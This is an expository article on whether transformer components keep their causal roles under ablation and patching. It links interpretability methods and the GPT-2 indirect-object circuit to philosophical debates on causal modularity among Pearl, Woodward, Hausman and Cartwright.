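# Modularity of causal roles in neural networks: do components keep their roles when other components are changed?

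## Transformer components, ablation and structural equations

In theories of causation, a system is modular if intervening on some of its variables leaves the equations that determine all the others unchanged. (Network scientists use the word for a different property, a network's division into clusters.) Modularity matters to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its parts do. Researchers typically switch off one part, see how the output changes, and infer the part's causal role, such as copying a name or spotting a repeated word. A circuit is a set of such parts and their connections, proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. Researchers who use a circuit to predict what the network will do after a further change assume that the parts keep their roles. Since 2022, several experiments on language models have given reason to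 doubt that they always do.

### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. It first converts each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms that later work has mostly kept. Each token position has a residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. The stream itself does no computation. Layers read from it and add vectors to it, which lets later layers use the output of earlier ones.

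A layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a query vector from the stream and compares it with key vectors from the same position and every earlier one. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, multiplies the average by its output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at the query's position. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The MLP processes each position separately, passing the stream at that position through a set of neurons with a non-linear response and adding the result back.

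The heads of a layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, so the whole update fits on one line:

stream after the layer = stream before it + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) still starts from this equation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether an attention head, a whole layer or a single neuron. In GPT-2, the MLP layer reads the stream after the heads in the same layer have written to it. In the Pythia models that Rushing and Nanda study, the heads and the MLP layer read the stream at the same time, so no component comes after a head in the last layer.

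### From the sum to a score

After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream (roughly, divides the vector by its own size) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies the simplest case, a model without MLP layers, where the stream is exactly the sum of the embeddings and the head outputs.

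As a made-up example, suppose the stream has only two entries, three components write to it, and the right answer is "Mary". The vectors they write, shown in the table, add up to (7, 1). One common form of normalization divides by the root mean square of the entries, here √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. If the unembedding weights for "Mary" are (2, 1), the logit for "Mary" is (2 × 7 + 1 × 1)/5 = 3.

| Component | Writes to the stream | Product with (2, 1) | Direct effect on the logit |
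|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 2) | 12 | 2.4 |
| B | (4, −2) | 6 | 1.2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −3 | −0.6 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | 15 | 3.0 |

The last column gives each component's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the answer's score without passing through later components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this quantity direct logit attribution and extends it to the difference between the logits of two tokens, such as "Mary" and "John". The score splits into separate terms only while the divisor stays at 5. Because the divisor depends on all three vectors, the direct effect is defined with the divisor fixed at its value in the original run.

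A component with a small direct effect can still matter a lot. If B computes its output from something A wrote, then part of B's 1.2 is due to A. A's row doesn't show that part, so researchers have to intervene to find it.

### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation replaces a component's output in the middle of a run, and the rest of the network then computes from the new value. The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may depend on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset, and removing it does damage unrelated to the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

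Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt. Both keep the network closer to its usual range of values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and leave whatever is constant. For example, a mean-ablated head that normally writes "Mary" no longer carries that name, but it may still carry the information that a name belongs there. What an ablation removes therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues study sentences in which one name occurs twice. They took their averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that a name repeats.

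Activation patching replaces an internal value on one input with the value from another input, and the experimenter picks the two inputs so that they differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the outputs of its MLP layers, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one layer's output with the saved one. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the layer handles information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and concern a location, so the patch doesn't change that information. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead identify the parts that handle language.

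The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Noising copies a value from an altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original one, and tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a value from the original run into the corrupted one, and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that neither test can replace the other. If a component C responds only when A and B are both intact, noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising A restores the behaviour but noising A changes nothing, so an experimenter who only noised components one at a time would miss both A and B.

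### A forward pass as a system of equations

All these operations can be described in the same causal terms. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how a forward pass, one run of the network from prompt to output, can be treated as a structural causal model. Such a model has outside variables, whose values are set outside the model, and inside variables, each with a structural equation. The equation gives the variable's value for any values of its direct causes, including values set by an intervention. In a transformer, the prompt is the outside input, the activations and logits are the inside variables, and the weights determine the equations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this framing as standard in mechanistic interpretability.

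The system is deterministic. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the network has no internal randomness, so the prompt and the intervention together determine every value. The system also has no loops, because later layers never feed into earlier ones and attention in these models never uses later positions in the text. One can therefore compute the variables in order, each from those before it.

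An intervention deletes one equation and writes a constant in its place. Take a network with two components, in which the prompt supplies the number x:

a = 2x

b = a + 1

y = a + b

With x = 1, the values are a = 2, b = 3 and y = 5. Ablating the first component sets a to 0. The second equation is still b = a + 1, so b falls to 1, and y also falls to 1. The score drops by 4, of which 2 comes from losing a's own term in the sum and 2 from the fall in b. This intervention is written do(a = 0) in causal theory. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines interventions on networks in the same way, with chosen activations held at given values while the rest of the network operates as usual.

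Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching all set a component's output to a constant, and differ only in which constant they use. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call these hard interventions and distinguish them from soft ones, which replace the component's function with a new one.

Economists and epidemiologists seldom know the equations of the systems they study and can rarely intervene at will. McGrath and colleagues observe that researchers studying neural networks are in nearly the opposite position. They know the causal model exactly, down to single parameters, and can read or overwrite any variable. But they do not know what the components mean, because nothing in the weights labels a component as a copier of names. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that the low-level causal facts about a network are already available but do not help anyone understand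 it. A causal role is therefore a second description that researchers add to equations they already have.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about such roles comes from one task in one model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is much smaller than current systems, but researchers have studied its behaviour on this task unusually closely, and work from 2026, including Asiaee's, still uses it as a test case.

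The indirect object identification (IOI) task is to predict the next word of a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 examples and was positive in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it requires the correct name to have a higher logit than every other token, not just the wrong name.

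A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 attention heads. They found these heads by working backwards from the logits with path patching, which lets a change travel only along chosen connections. The heads fall into seven groups. Below, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero.

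- Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and write down where the earlier one stood.
- Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about each token to the token after it, so that "went" carries a trace of the "John" before it.
- Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) use that trace to attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and so give the same signal as the duplicate-token heads by another route.
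- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), named after the subject S, carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it into the output.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names, but write against them, which lowers the score of the right answer.
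- Backup name mover heads, eight of them in layers 9 to 11, do not normally move the name to the output but take on that job when the name movers are out of action.

Wang and colleagues based these labels on measurements. For the name movers, they found an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and they tested separately whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through a head's value and output weights as if the head were attending only to that name, and checked which tokens the result favoured. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The attention weight was measured in the intact network, and the copying test was done on each head's weights, leaving out the other heads in its layer and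 all later layers. Neither measurement covers a run in which another head is missing, so they don't show whether a name mover such as head 9.9 keeps its role when another head is switched off.

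## The modularity condition in theories of causation

Economists faced a similar problem in the 1930s and 1940s, when Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo asked which relations estimated from past data would still hold after a change of policy. They called a relation autonomous to the degree that it would survive changes elsewhere in the economy. In 1944 Haavelmo illustrated this with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure exactly how top speed depends on the accelerator and use the result to drive at a chosen speed. But this relation has little autonomy, far less than the laws of friction and heat behind it, because a fault in any working part of the car can change it.

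The computer scientist Judea Pearl built this idea into a general theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that each equation in Pearl's models stands for a distinct mechanism, and that the mechanisms are autonomous in roughly the econometricians' sense, meaning that one can disrupt any of them without disrupting the rest. Setting a variable removes it from its old mechanism and places it under a new one "while keeping all other mechanisms undisturbed". An ablation, which replaces one equation with a constant, has the same form.

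The philosophers Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, made this assumption an explicit condition on a system of equations. For any set of the system's variables, there must be some range of values such that intervening to set the variables within that range changes only the equations with one of those variables on the left-hand side.

The condition covers interventions on one variable or on several at once, and exempts only the equations that the intervention overrides. It only has to hold within a range of changes, so a system can satisfy it if modest changes to a variable leave the other equations intact, even if drastic changes alter them. For example, an account of attention heads could still meet the condition if it held under small changes to a head's output but failed under zero ablation.

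### Interventions and invariance

What the condition requires depends on what counts as an intervention. Pearl's definition creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to explain causation in terms of interventions. If an intervention on X must by definition preserve the mechanism leading from X to Y, one already needs to know about that mechanism to apply the definition. Woodward therefore defines an intervention on X relative to a second variable Y, without mentioning the link between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four requirements:

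- The intervention alone determines the value of X and overrides its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It does not itself result from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- It leaves the other causes of Y at their old values, apart from those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

A drug trial can violate the second requirement. If taking a pill makes patients hopeful, and hope helps them recover, giving them the pill affects recovery by a route other than the drug.

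An earlier definition of an intervention, in Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), also requires that the intervention leave the relations between Y and its other causes unchanged. Part of what modularity demands is thus already in the definition. An example in Gallow's *A Theory of Structural Determination* shows why this matters. A digital scale converts the force a person exerts on it into pounds. Someone could bring that force to zero by putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale, so that the person won't step on it. But the rat also adds five pounds to every reading, which changes the scale's equation, so putting it there is not an intervention. A manipulation of this kind doesn't refute modularity, because the condition requires only that some manipulation exist, at least in principle, that leaves the other equations unchanged.

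Woodward calls a relation "invariant" if it continues to hold under interventions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn the penny into a dime. An equation that gives a plant's height as a weighted sum of the water and fertilizer it receives may be invariant under modest changes in either quantity, though it would fail if someone heated the plant to 1000°C. On this view invariance is a matter of degree. An equation that holds over a limited range can still explain what happens within that range, and equations with wider ranges give deeper explanations.

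Woodward distinguishes two forms of invariance in equations like the one for the plant. In the first, the equation keeps its form and coefficients when the quantities on its right-hand side change. In the second, which Woodward calls coefficient invariance, one can change each coefficient without changing any other. Something could then interfere with the effect of water on the plant's growth without changing the effect of fertilizer. This second form makes a system resemble a machine with independently changeable parts.

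### Why the do-operator needs the condition

To predict the effects of an intervention such as do(a = 0), one needs to know how the rest of the system will behave. Under modularity, the mechanisms that determine the other variables stay the same.

In a causal system without loops, and with independent outside influences on each variable, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable. Each factor gives the probability of a variable's value given the values of its direct causes, or "parents":

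p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_N | parents of x_N)

*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) defines modularity in terms of these factors: each one stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. An intervention on one variable xᵢ then replaces one factor. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the resulting formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

p after the intervention = p_new(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) × the product of the old p(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ) for every j other than i

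For do(xᵢ = c), the new factor is 1 when xᵢ equals c and 0 otherwise.

A made-up barometer example illustrates the formula. Suppose the air pressure is low on 30% of days. A storm follows on 80% of the low-pressure days and on 10% of the others, and the barometer always shows the pressure correctly. The probability of a storm given a low reading is therefore 0.8. Now suppose someone sets the needle to "low" every day. This changes the barometer's factor but not the factors for pressure and storms. The probability of a storm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the same as before the needle was set.

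All three percentages in that sum come from days on which nobody touched the barometer. If fixing the needle in place also changed how often low pressure brought a storm, the sum would give the wrong answer, and we couldn't work out the right one from those data. Gallow similarly notes that without modularity, we cannot use structural equations to calculate the downstream effects of setting a variable. *Causality in the human niche* adds that there would also be no do-calculus, Pearl's rules for deriving the effects of interventions from observations.

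A deterministic case is closer to a transformer. Gallow adapts one from Pearl in which two riflemen aim at a deserter and wait for their captain's order. Writing 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are

left fires = order given

right fires = order given

deserter dies = the larger of "left fires" and "right fires"

Suppose the captain gives no order, and an intervention makes the left rifleman fire. This removes the first equation and leaves the other two, so the right rifleman doesn't fire and the deserter dies. Now suppose the captain does give the order, and an intervention stops the left rifleman from firing. The deserter still dies, because the right rifleman fires as ordered. The intervention doesn't change the outcome, but the system is still modular because the right rifleman follows the same rule in every case. An ablation that barely changes a network's answer is therefore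 not, by itself, evidence against modularity.

Modularity also lets researchers combine interventions. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) points out that if one intervention leaves all other dependencies intact, a researcher can make several at once and isolate the effect along a chosen path. Path patching, the method used to find the circuit for the indirect object task, relies on interventions of this kind.

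### Two sets of equations that fit the same observations

Observation alone cannot show whether a set of equations is modular. Suppose a system obeys the equations

Y = 2X

Z = X + 3Y

X affects Z both directly and through Y. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = X + 3 × 2X = 7X, so the pair {Y = 2X, Z = 7X} is true whenever the first pair is true and nobody intervenes. Econometricians call the second pair the reduced form. No amount of passive data on X, Y and Z can distinguish the two pairs, but they give different values of Z once someone intervenes on Y, as the table shows for X = 1.

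| Situation | Z in the actual system | Z according to the reduced form |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 7 | 7 |
| An intervention sets Y to 0 | 1 | 7 |
| A change to Y's mechanism makes Y = 5X | 16 | 7 |

In the second row, the true relation between Z and X has become Z = X. The intervention was on Y, which does not appear in Z = 7X, so that equation should still hold. It does not, so the reduced form is not modular. The original pair passes this test because Z = X + 3Y gives the right value in all three rows.

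The failure comes from the coefficient 7, which equals 1 + 2 × 3. The 2 belongs to Y's mechanism, so any change to that mechanism also changes the 7 in the equation for Z. Woodward therefore calls the coefficients of a reduced form entangled. In his own example, from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, two variables influence each other, and a change in how strongly one acts on the other shifts all four coefficients of the reduced form. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes the more general point that rewriting a system in an equivalent form can turn a change to one equation into changes to many.

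Both pairs are algebraically correct. In a different system, X might affect Y and Z separately, and Y might not affect Z at all. Setting Y to 0 would then leave Z at 7, and {Y = 2X, Z = 7X} would be the modular pair. Woodward argues that among systems of equations that fit the same observations, at most one has both forms of invariance. The modularity condition therefore distinguishes between descriptions that fit the observations equally well, but identifying the modular one requires intervening on the system or already knowing its mechanisms.

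### Three things modularity is not

The equation Z = 7X also shows how modularity differs from a weaker property, which Hausman and Woodward call level invariance. If an intervention sets X to 10, Y becomes 20 and Z becomes 70, as the equation implies. Z = 7X holds under changes in its own right-hand variable, but the pair of equations it belongs to is not modular. Cartwright (2009), in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*, treats level invariance as a separate thesis from the others in Hausman and Woodward's paper. An experimenter who varied a head's inputs and found that the head always responded by the same rule would have evidence of level invariance, but testing modularity would also require intervening on other components.

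Some authors use "modularity" for an assumption about a single equation. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) studies how to infer the causes of one variable Y from data gathered in several environments. Its modularity assumption is that no environment changes the function that determines Y or the distribution of its random noise, though environments may intervene on Y's causes. This is enough to infer the causes of Y, but it does not constrain the equations for the other variables.

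In psychology and the philosophy of mind, "module" usually has the meaning Jerry Fodor gave it in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983): a specialised mental system, such as one for parsing speech, that works fast and has little access to information in the rest of the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. Fodor's property concerns which information a system can use, whereas causal modularity concerns whether the rule by which a system responds stays the same when other parts are changed. An MLP layer that can use the output of every earlier layer would make a poor Fodor module, but its equation could still stay the same when other layers are changed.

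A system can also meet the causal modularity condition without having the clusters that network scientists look for. The system X, Y, Z above meets the condition but has no clusters, because every pair of its variables is linked. Evidence that a neural network's connections form clusters therefore doesn't settle whether its components are causally modular.

### Why distinct mechanisms should be separately alterable

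Woodward gives a philosophical argument for the condition, which a later book states more directly. It has three premises:

1. Each equation in a correct causal model represents a distinct mechanism.
2. Mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible in principle to change any one of them without changing the others.
3. An intervention on a variable interferes with the mechanism that determines that variable and with no other.

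It follows that one can, in principle, intervene on any variable and leave the equations for all the others unchanged.

The first and third premises mostly fix how to use the words "model" and "intervention". The argument depends mainly on the second, which is that distinct mechanisms "should be changeable (in principle) independently of one another", in the book's words as quoted in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. The phrase "in principle" means that the experiment need not be feasible, since Woodward requires only that it make sense hypothetically.

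Woodward offers two reasons to accept this. First, if water and fertilizer act on a plant through different mechanisms, it should make sense to suppose that something disrupts one but not the other. Otherwise, it is hard to see what it means to say that there are two mechanisms. Second, setting a variable in a linear system removes the influence of its usual causes, which amounts to setting the coefficients in its own equation to zero. If that also changed coefficients in other equations, the manipulation would not count as an intervention, and there would be no definite answer to what would happen if one changed that variable alone.

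A critic can reply that the second premise makes modularity true by definition. If mechanisms count as distinct only when they can be altered separately, any apparent failure of modularity shows only that someone wrote two equations for one mechanism. Someone who told mechanisms apart by their physical parts could find two that share a part and cannot change separately. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, rejects the conclusion and holds that causal systems generally lack the property. Woodward is more cautious in a footnote, where he denies that the growth of a real plant must satisfy coefficient invariance and presents the condition as one that systems of linear equations sometimes meet. But in *What Is a Mechanism?*, Woodward (2002) later made modularity a requirement on the parts of mechanisms in general.

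This disagreement stems from the question of whether modularity is a property of a system or of a description of it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) applies it to variables and models. A model with one variable for an object's colour and another for its exact shade is not modular, because nobody can change the colour from red to blue and keep the shade scarlet. The problem lies in the choice of variables, and dropping one of them solves it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) instead treats modularity as an assumption about the system, namely that its mechanisms do not interact and its behaviour depends only on what they do in aggregate. The paper recommends treating this assumption as an approximation, since a modular model leaves out interactions that nobody knows about or can control.

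The reduced-form example supports the first view to some extent, since one system has both a modular and a non-modular description. It also shows that the choice of description isn't arbitrary, because interventions determine which one is modular. So a claim that a transformer is modular is incomplete until it specifies the equations. The network might satisfy the modularity condition under the equations its weights determine but violate it under those implied by a set of role labels.

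Hausman and Woodward originally used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, on which many methods for inferring causes from statistics depend. Under this condition, once one knows the values of a variable's direct causes, its own value gives no further information about any variable except its effects. They argue, roughly, that when a variable's direct causes are held fixed, any variation left in it must come from influences that act on it alone. Such variation resembles an intervention. By modularity, an intervention on a variable affects only that variable and its effects, so the leftover variation should be unrelated to everything else.

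Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition*, add that violations of the condition would involve spontaneous correlations, which people who think of causes as means of manipulation do not expect. The proof is controversial. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls it invalid. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) agrees and blames their formulation of modularity. It finds that reformulating modularity would make the argument valid, though perhaps not very informative. Hausman and Woodward had already restated the argument in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), in response to Cartwright's earlier criticisms.

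The dispute matters less for a transformer than for an economy. In a deterministic network, a component's direct causes determine its output, so when they are held fixed, the output can't vary and can't correlate with anything. Every component therefore satisfies the causal Markov condition trivially, whether or not its role changes when an experimenter ablates another component.

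## Cartwright's case against modularity, and the replies

Cartwright accepts that some causal systems are modular, but she claims that many ordinary machines are not. The parts of these machines plainly cause things to happen, so she concludes that modularity cannot be part of what causation is. She describes the idea behind modularity as each effect in a system being able to take any value in its range, whatever values the other effects take. She distinguishes two ways this could be true.

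In one version of modularity, for each effect there could be another system with the same laws, except that a new law holds that effect at a chosen value. Pearl relies on this version, which we can call law replacement, and the do-operator has the same form. In the other version, each effect has its own private cause, which can combine with the effect's other causes to give it any value in its range. Setting an effect this way leaves the laws unchanged.

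Cartwright's 2001 paper mostly attacks the claim about private causes, partly because she found it more explicitly defended than the claim about law replacement, which she discusses only briefly. She thinks that laws arise from stable arrangements of parts, so she accepts that other laws are possible. But she sees no reason to assume that there is always a possible arrangement that changes one law and leaves the others as they are.

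### Systems with a private cause for every effect

Cartwright limits her argument to linear, deterministic systems, and calls such a system "epistemically convenient" if every effect in it has a private cause. Adding private causes to the earlier X, Y, Z example gives

X = u₁

Y = 2X + u₂

Z = X + 3Y + u₃

The value of one u must not restrict the values of the others, the u's must be statistically independent, and none of them may be certain to equal zero.

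These conditions make it easy to test causal claims by varying one factor at a time. To measure how strongly Y affects Z, an experimenter raises u₂ by 1 and holds u₁ and u₃ fixed. Y rises by 1 and Z by 3, the coefficient in the third equation. Cartwright proves that in an epistemically convenient system, a true regression equation is causally correct if and only if it predicts the differences that result from varying each u. The proof also assumes, among other things, that no two quantities are functionally related unless causal laws make them so.

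Cartwright points out that the theorem is less useful than it looks. For example, raising u₁ by 1 raises Z by 7, but an experimenter can tell that this fits the coefficients 1 and 3 only if they already know that Y rises by 2. This problem disappears if the experimenter has a complete set of equations, one for each variable, and tests them together.

Without u₂, Y = 2X, and an experimenter can change Y only through u₁. Raising u₁ by 1 raises Y by 2 and Z by 7. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5, which overstates Y's effect on Z because X also affects Z directly. An experimenter who knows that the direct effect contributes 1 can subtract it first, and (7 − 1)/2 gives the correct answer, 3. So the system still has definite causal relations without a private cause for Y, and an experimenter can still measure them.

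### The bolted toaster

In the toaster Cartwright describes, heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate. This completes a circuit, and an electromagnet then pulls on a catch and releases a lever. The lever moves the toast rack and also breaks the circuit. If the toaster were epistemically convenient, some cause would affect the rack's movement without affecting the circuit. The rack has no such private cause, because it is bolted to the lever and moves exactly as the lever does.

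Daniel Hausman had argued that private causes are easy to find once we count everything an effect depends on. The full cause of the rack's movement includes the absence of disturbances and helping factors such as the bolts. The rack and the circuit share the lever as a cause, but are unlikely to share all these other factors.

Cartwright answers that disturbances tend to break the connection between a cause and its effect, whereas a private cause has to work alongside the other causes and adjust the result. She says the bolts are part of what makes this machine the one whose laws we are studying, since no general law connects levers with toast racks. She also asks where the required probabilities would come from. The bolts are always in place in toasters that match the design. Some of the toasters a factory turns out will have loose bolts, but those toasters may well have other faults too,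 so the factors might not be independent.

The bolts matter more if modularity means law replacement. Holding the bolted rack still by hand would also stop the lever. But an engineer could unbolt the rack, hold it still, and let the lever break the circuit as before. This would change the law for the rack but not the law for the circuit. For Cartwright, the unbolted toaster is a different machine. A defender of law replacement can agree, because law replacement requires only a possible system in which one law differs. The toaster is therefore a good counterexample to private causes but a weaker one to law replacement.

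### Sealed devices and bombs that nobody can defuse

Suppose a mechanism works only in a vacuum, and its makers seal it so well that nobody can affect one part without affecting all of them. Or suppose someone builds a bomb that nobody can defuse. If causation requires private causes, then either such devices are impossible or the steps inside them are not causes and effects. Cartwright finds both conclusions implausible. The devices do not seem impossible in the way a perpetual motion machine is, and the steps inside them could pass other tests for causation, such as transferring energy or making the next step more probable. She also finds it odd that whether C causes E should depend on how C comes about rather than on how C and E are related.

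Woodward (2008), in *Invariance, Modularity, and all That*, answers by asking how the tides would change if an intervention doubled the distance between the earth and the moon. Such an intervention may be physically impossible, because any process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides in some other way. But Newtonian mechanics still lets us calculate the moon's own effect, and Woodward thinks this is enough for the question to make sense.

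Woodward's other example comes from neuroscience and resembles the problem of ablating part of a network. Karl Lashley wanted to know whether the visual cortex helps blind rats run a maze, but he could not destroy enough of it without damaging neighbouring areas. So he damaged different neighbouring areas in different groups of rats, sparing the hippocampus in one group and the auditory cortex in another. All the groups did worse in the maze. Woodward reads this as an attempt to infer from several imperfect interventions what an ideal intervention on the visual cortex alone would have done.

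This reply deals with the bomb, since we can use physics to work out what would happen if the fuse failed even when nobody can make it fail. But it defends a weaker claim than the one Cartwright attacks. A hypothetical failure of the fuse has no probability distribution, and no experimenter can use it. In *Two Theorems on Invariance and Causality*, Cartwright says her results require only that nature allow certain kinds of variation, not that people be able to set variables at will. A well-sealed device might not allow even that variation. Woodward admits that it is unclear in what sense interventions must be possible, and how far one can stretch the notion before it stops being useful.

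### A test mistaken for a truth condition

Following the philosopher Arthur Fine, Cartwright suggests that defenders of modularity think every causal system has private causes because they confuse what makes a causal claim true with what would make it easy to test. According to Woodward, her 2002 paper compares them to someone who measures length with a foot ruler and concludes that we cannot talk about the size of a molecule.

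Cartwright adds that even someone willing to define causation by a test would have no good reason to choose this one. In the X, Y, Z system, the experimenter needs the same kind of knowledge with or without u₂, namely how much any other route to Z contributes. Without u₂, the experimenter had to know that the other route from u₁ contributed 1, and with u₂, that any other route from u₂ contributes 0. Sometimes we can be confident that the value is zero. For example, factory hooters in Manchester sound at the hour when workers in London go home, and we know ways of sounding them that could not affect Londoners by any other route. In other cases we know how much the other route contributes and can subtract it.

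Drug trials usually deal with the placebo effect, the effect of patients' hopes on recovery, by subtraction. Researchers give the control group a dummy treatment that should raise the same hopes and compare the two groups, rather than looking for a way to give the drug without raising hopes. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it balances the other causes of recovery across the groups without removing the placebo effect. Cartwright concludes that standard practice does not depend on private causes. Woodward agrees about the practice, but says researchers are still trying to find out what an ideal intervention would do. On this view, the ideal intervention defines the question, and researchers may answer it by any reliable method. This answers the comparison with the foot ruler, but it does not show that such an intervention must be available for every causal relation.

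Part of the dispute is about whether passing a manipulation test is only sufficient for a relation to be causal, or also necessary. In her 2002 paper, Cartwright accepts that an equation is a true causal law if it is invariant under interventions on its right-hand variables, and considers this useful for testing causal hypotheses. She disputes the further thesis that each separate effect must be independently manipulable. In her 2006 paper, she raises a related objection to the proof of the causal Markov condition. According to Cartwright, the proof assumes only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain test, which leaves open that some causes fail the test and can't be used to manipulate their effects.

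Hausman and Woodward's 2004 restatement answers only some of Cartwright's criticisms and is not a full defence of modularity against her examples. They grant that her comments exposed gaps in their original argument, and say that some of her other criticisms do not persuade them. But they only reconstruct the argument for the causal Markov condition and question her claim that the condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products indeterministically.

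Pearl also defends law replacement by arguing that counterfactuals would be ambiguous without it. To say what Z would have been if Y had been different, we have to know what else stays the same. Cartwright replies that any rule that always gave a definite answer would remove the ambiguity. Suppose one cause fully determines two effects. We could adopt the rule that the first effect can differ only if the common cause does, in which case the second would differ too. She admits that we could not use this rule to find out whether the first effect causes the second, but she thinks this shows only that a method suited to one kind of system may not suit another.

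### The carburettor's geometry

The carburettor raises a different difficulty, because here several laws depend on one physical feature. Cartwright, in *Causation* (2004), describes how a car controls the gas (petrol) that enters a chamber before ignition. She later reprinted the paper in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007). The description involves four laws:

- The gas in the chamber depends on the airflow, the pumped gas and the gas leaving a part called the emulsion tube.
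- The airflow depends on the air pressure in the chamber.
- The gas leaving the tube depends on the gas in the tube and the air pressure in the chamber.
- The air pressure depends on the suction of the pistons and the setting of the throttle valve.

Each of the four laws contains at least one parameter that depends on the geometry of the chamber, so nobody can change one law alone. Doing so would take a new shape, which would change the other laws too. Pearl had illustrated modularity with a circuit diagram in which one could change each input separately. Cartwright replies that a separate mechanism for every causal connection would waste space and materials, so engineers design one shape to do several jobs. Her paper also describes a driver who wants faster acceleration and might widen the venturi, a passage that air flows through, to let in more gas. This would probably be counterproductive,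 because widening it also affects the drop in air pressure that sucks the gas out.

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that fixing a variable does not require changing the parameters of its equation. Suppose two objects are falling freely, with accelerations

a₁ = g

a₂ = g

Someone can grab the first object, which makes a₁ zero and leaves a₂ equal to g, even though nobody can change g for one object and not for the other. The hand adds a force that cancels gravity's effect on that object without changing gravity itself. In Pearl's terms, the hand overrules the first equation. In the same way, a mechanic could set the flow of gas from the emulsion tube by installing a regulator there, without changing the shape of the chamber.

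Pearl also argues that an intervention can be worth defining even if nobody can carry it out. For example, governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people from smoking. Researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer as the result of an ideal intervention on smoking, and can often infer it from feasible experiments. Because Pearl treats replacing an equation as a symbolic operation, separate from any physical change, he can say that it assumes nothing about what anyone can do to the system the equation describes.

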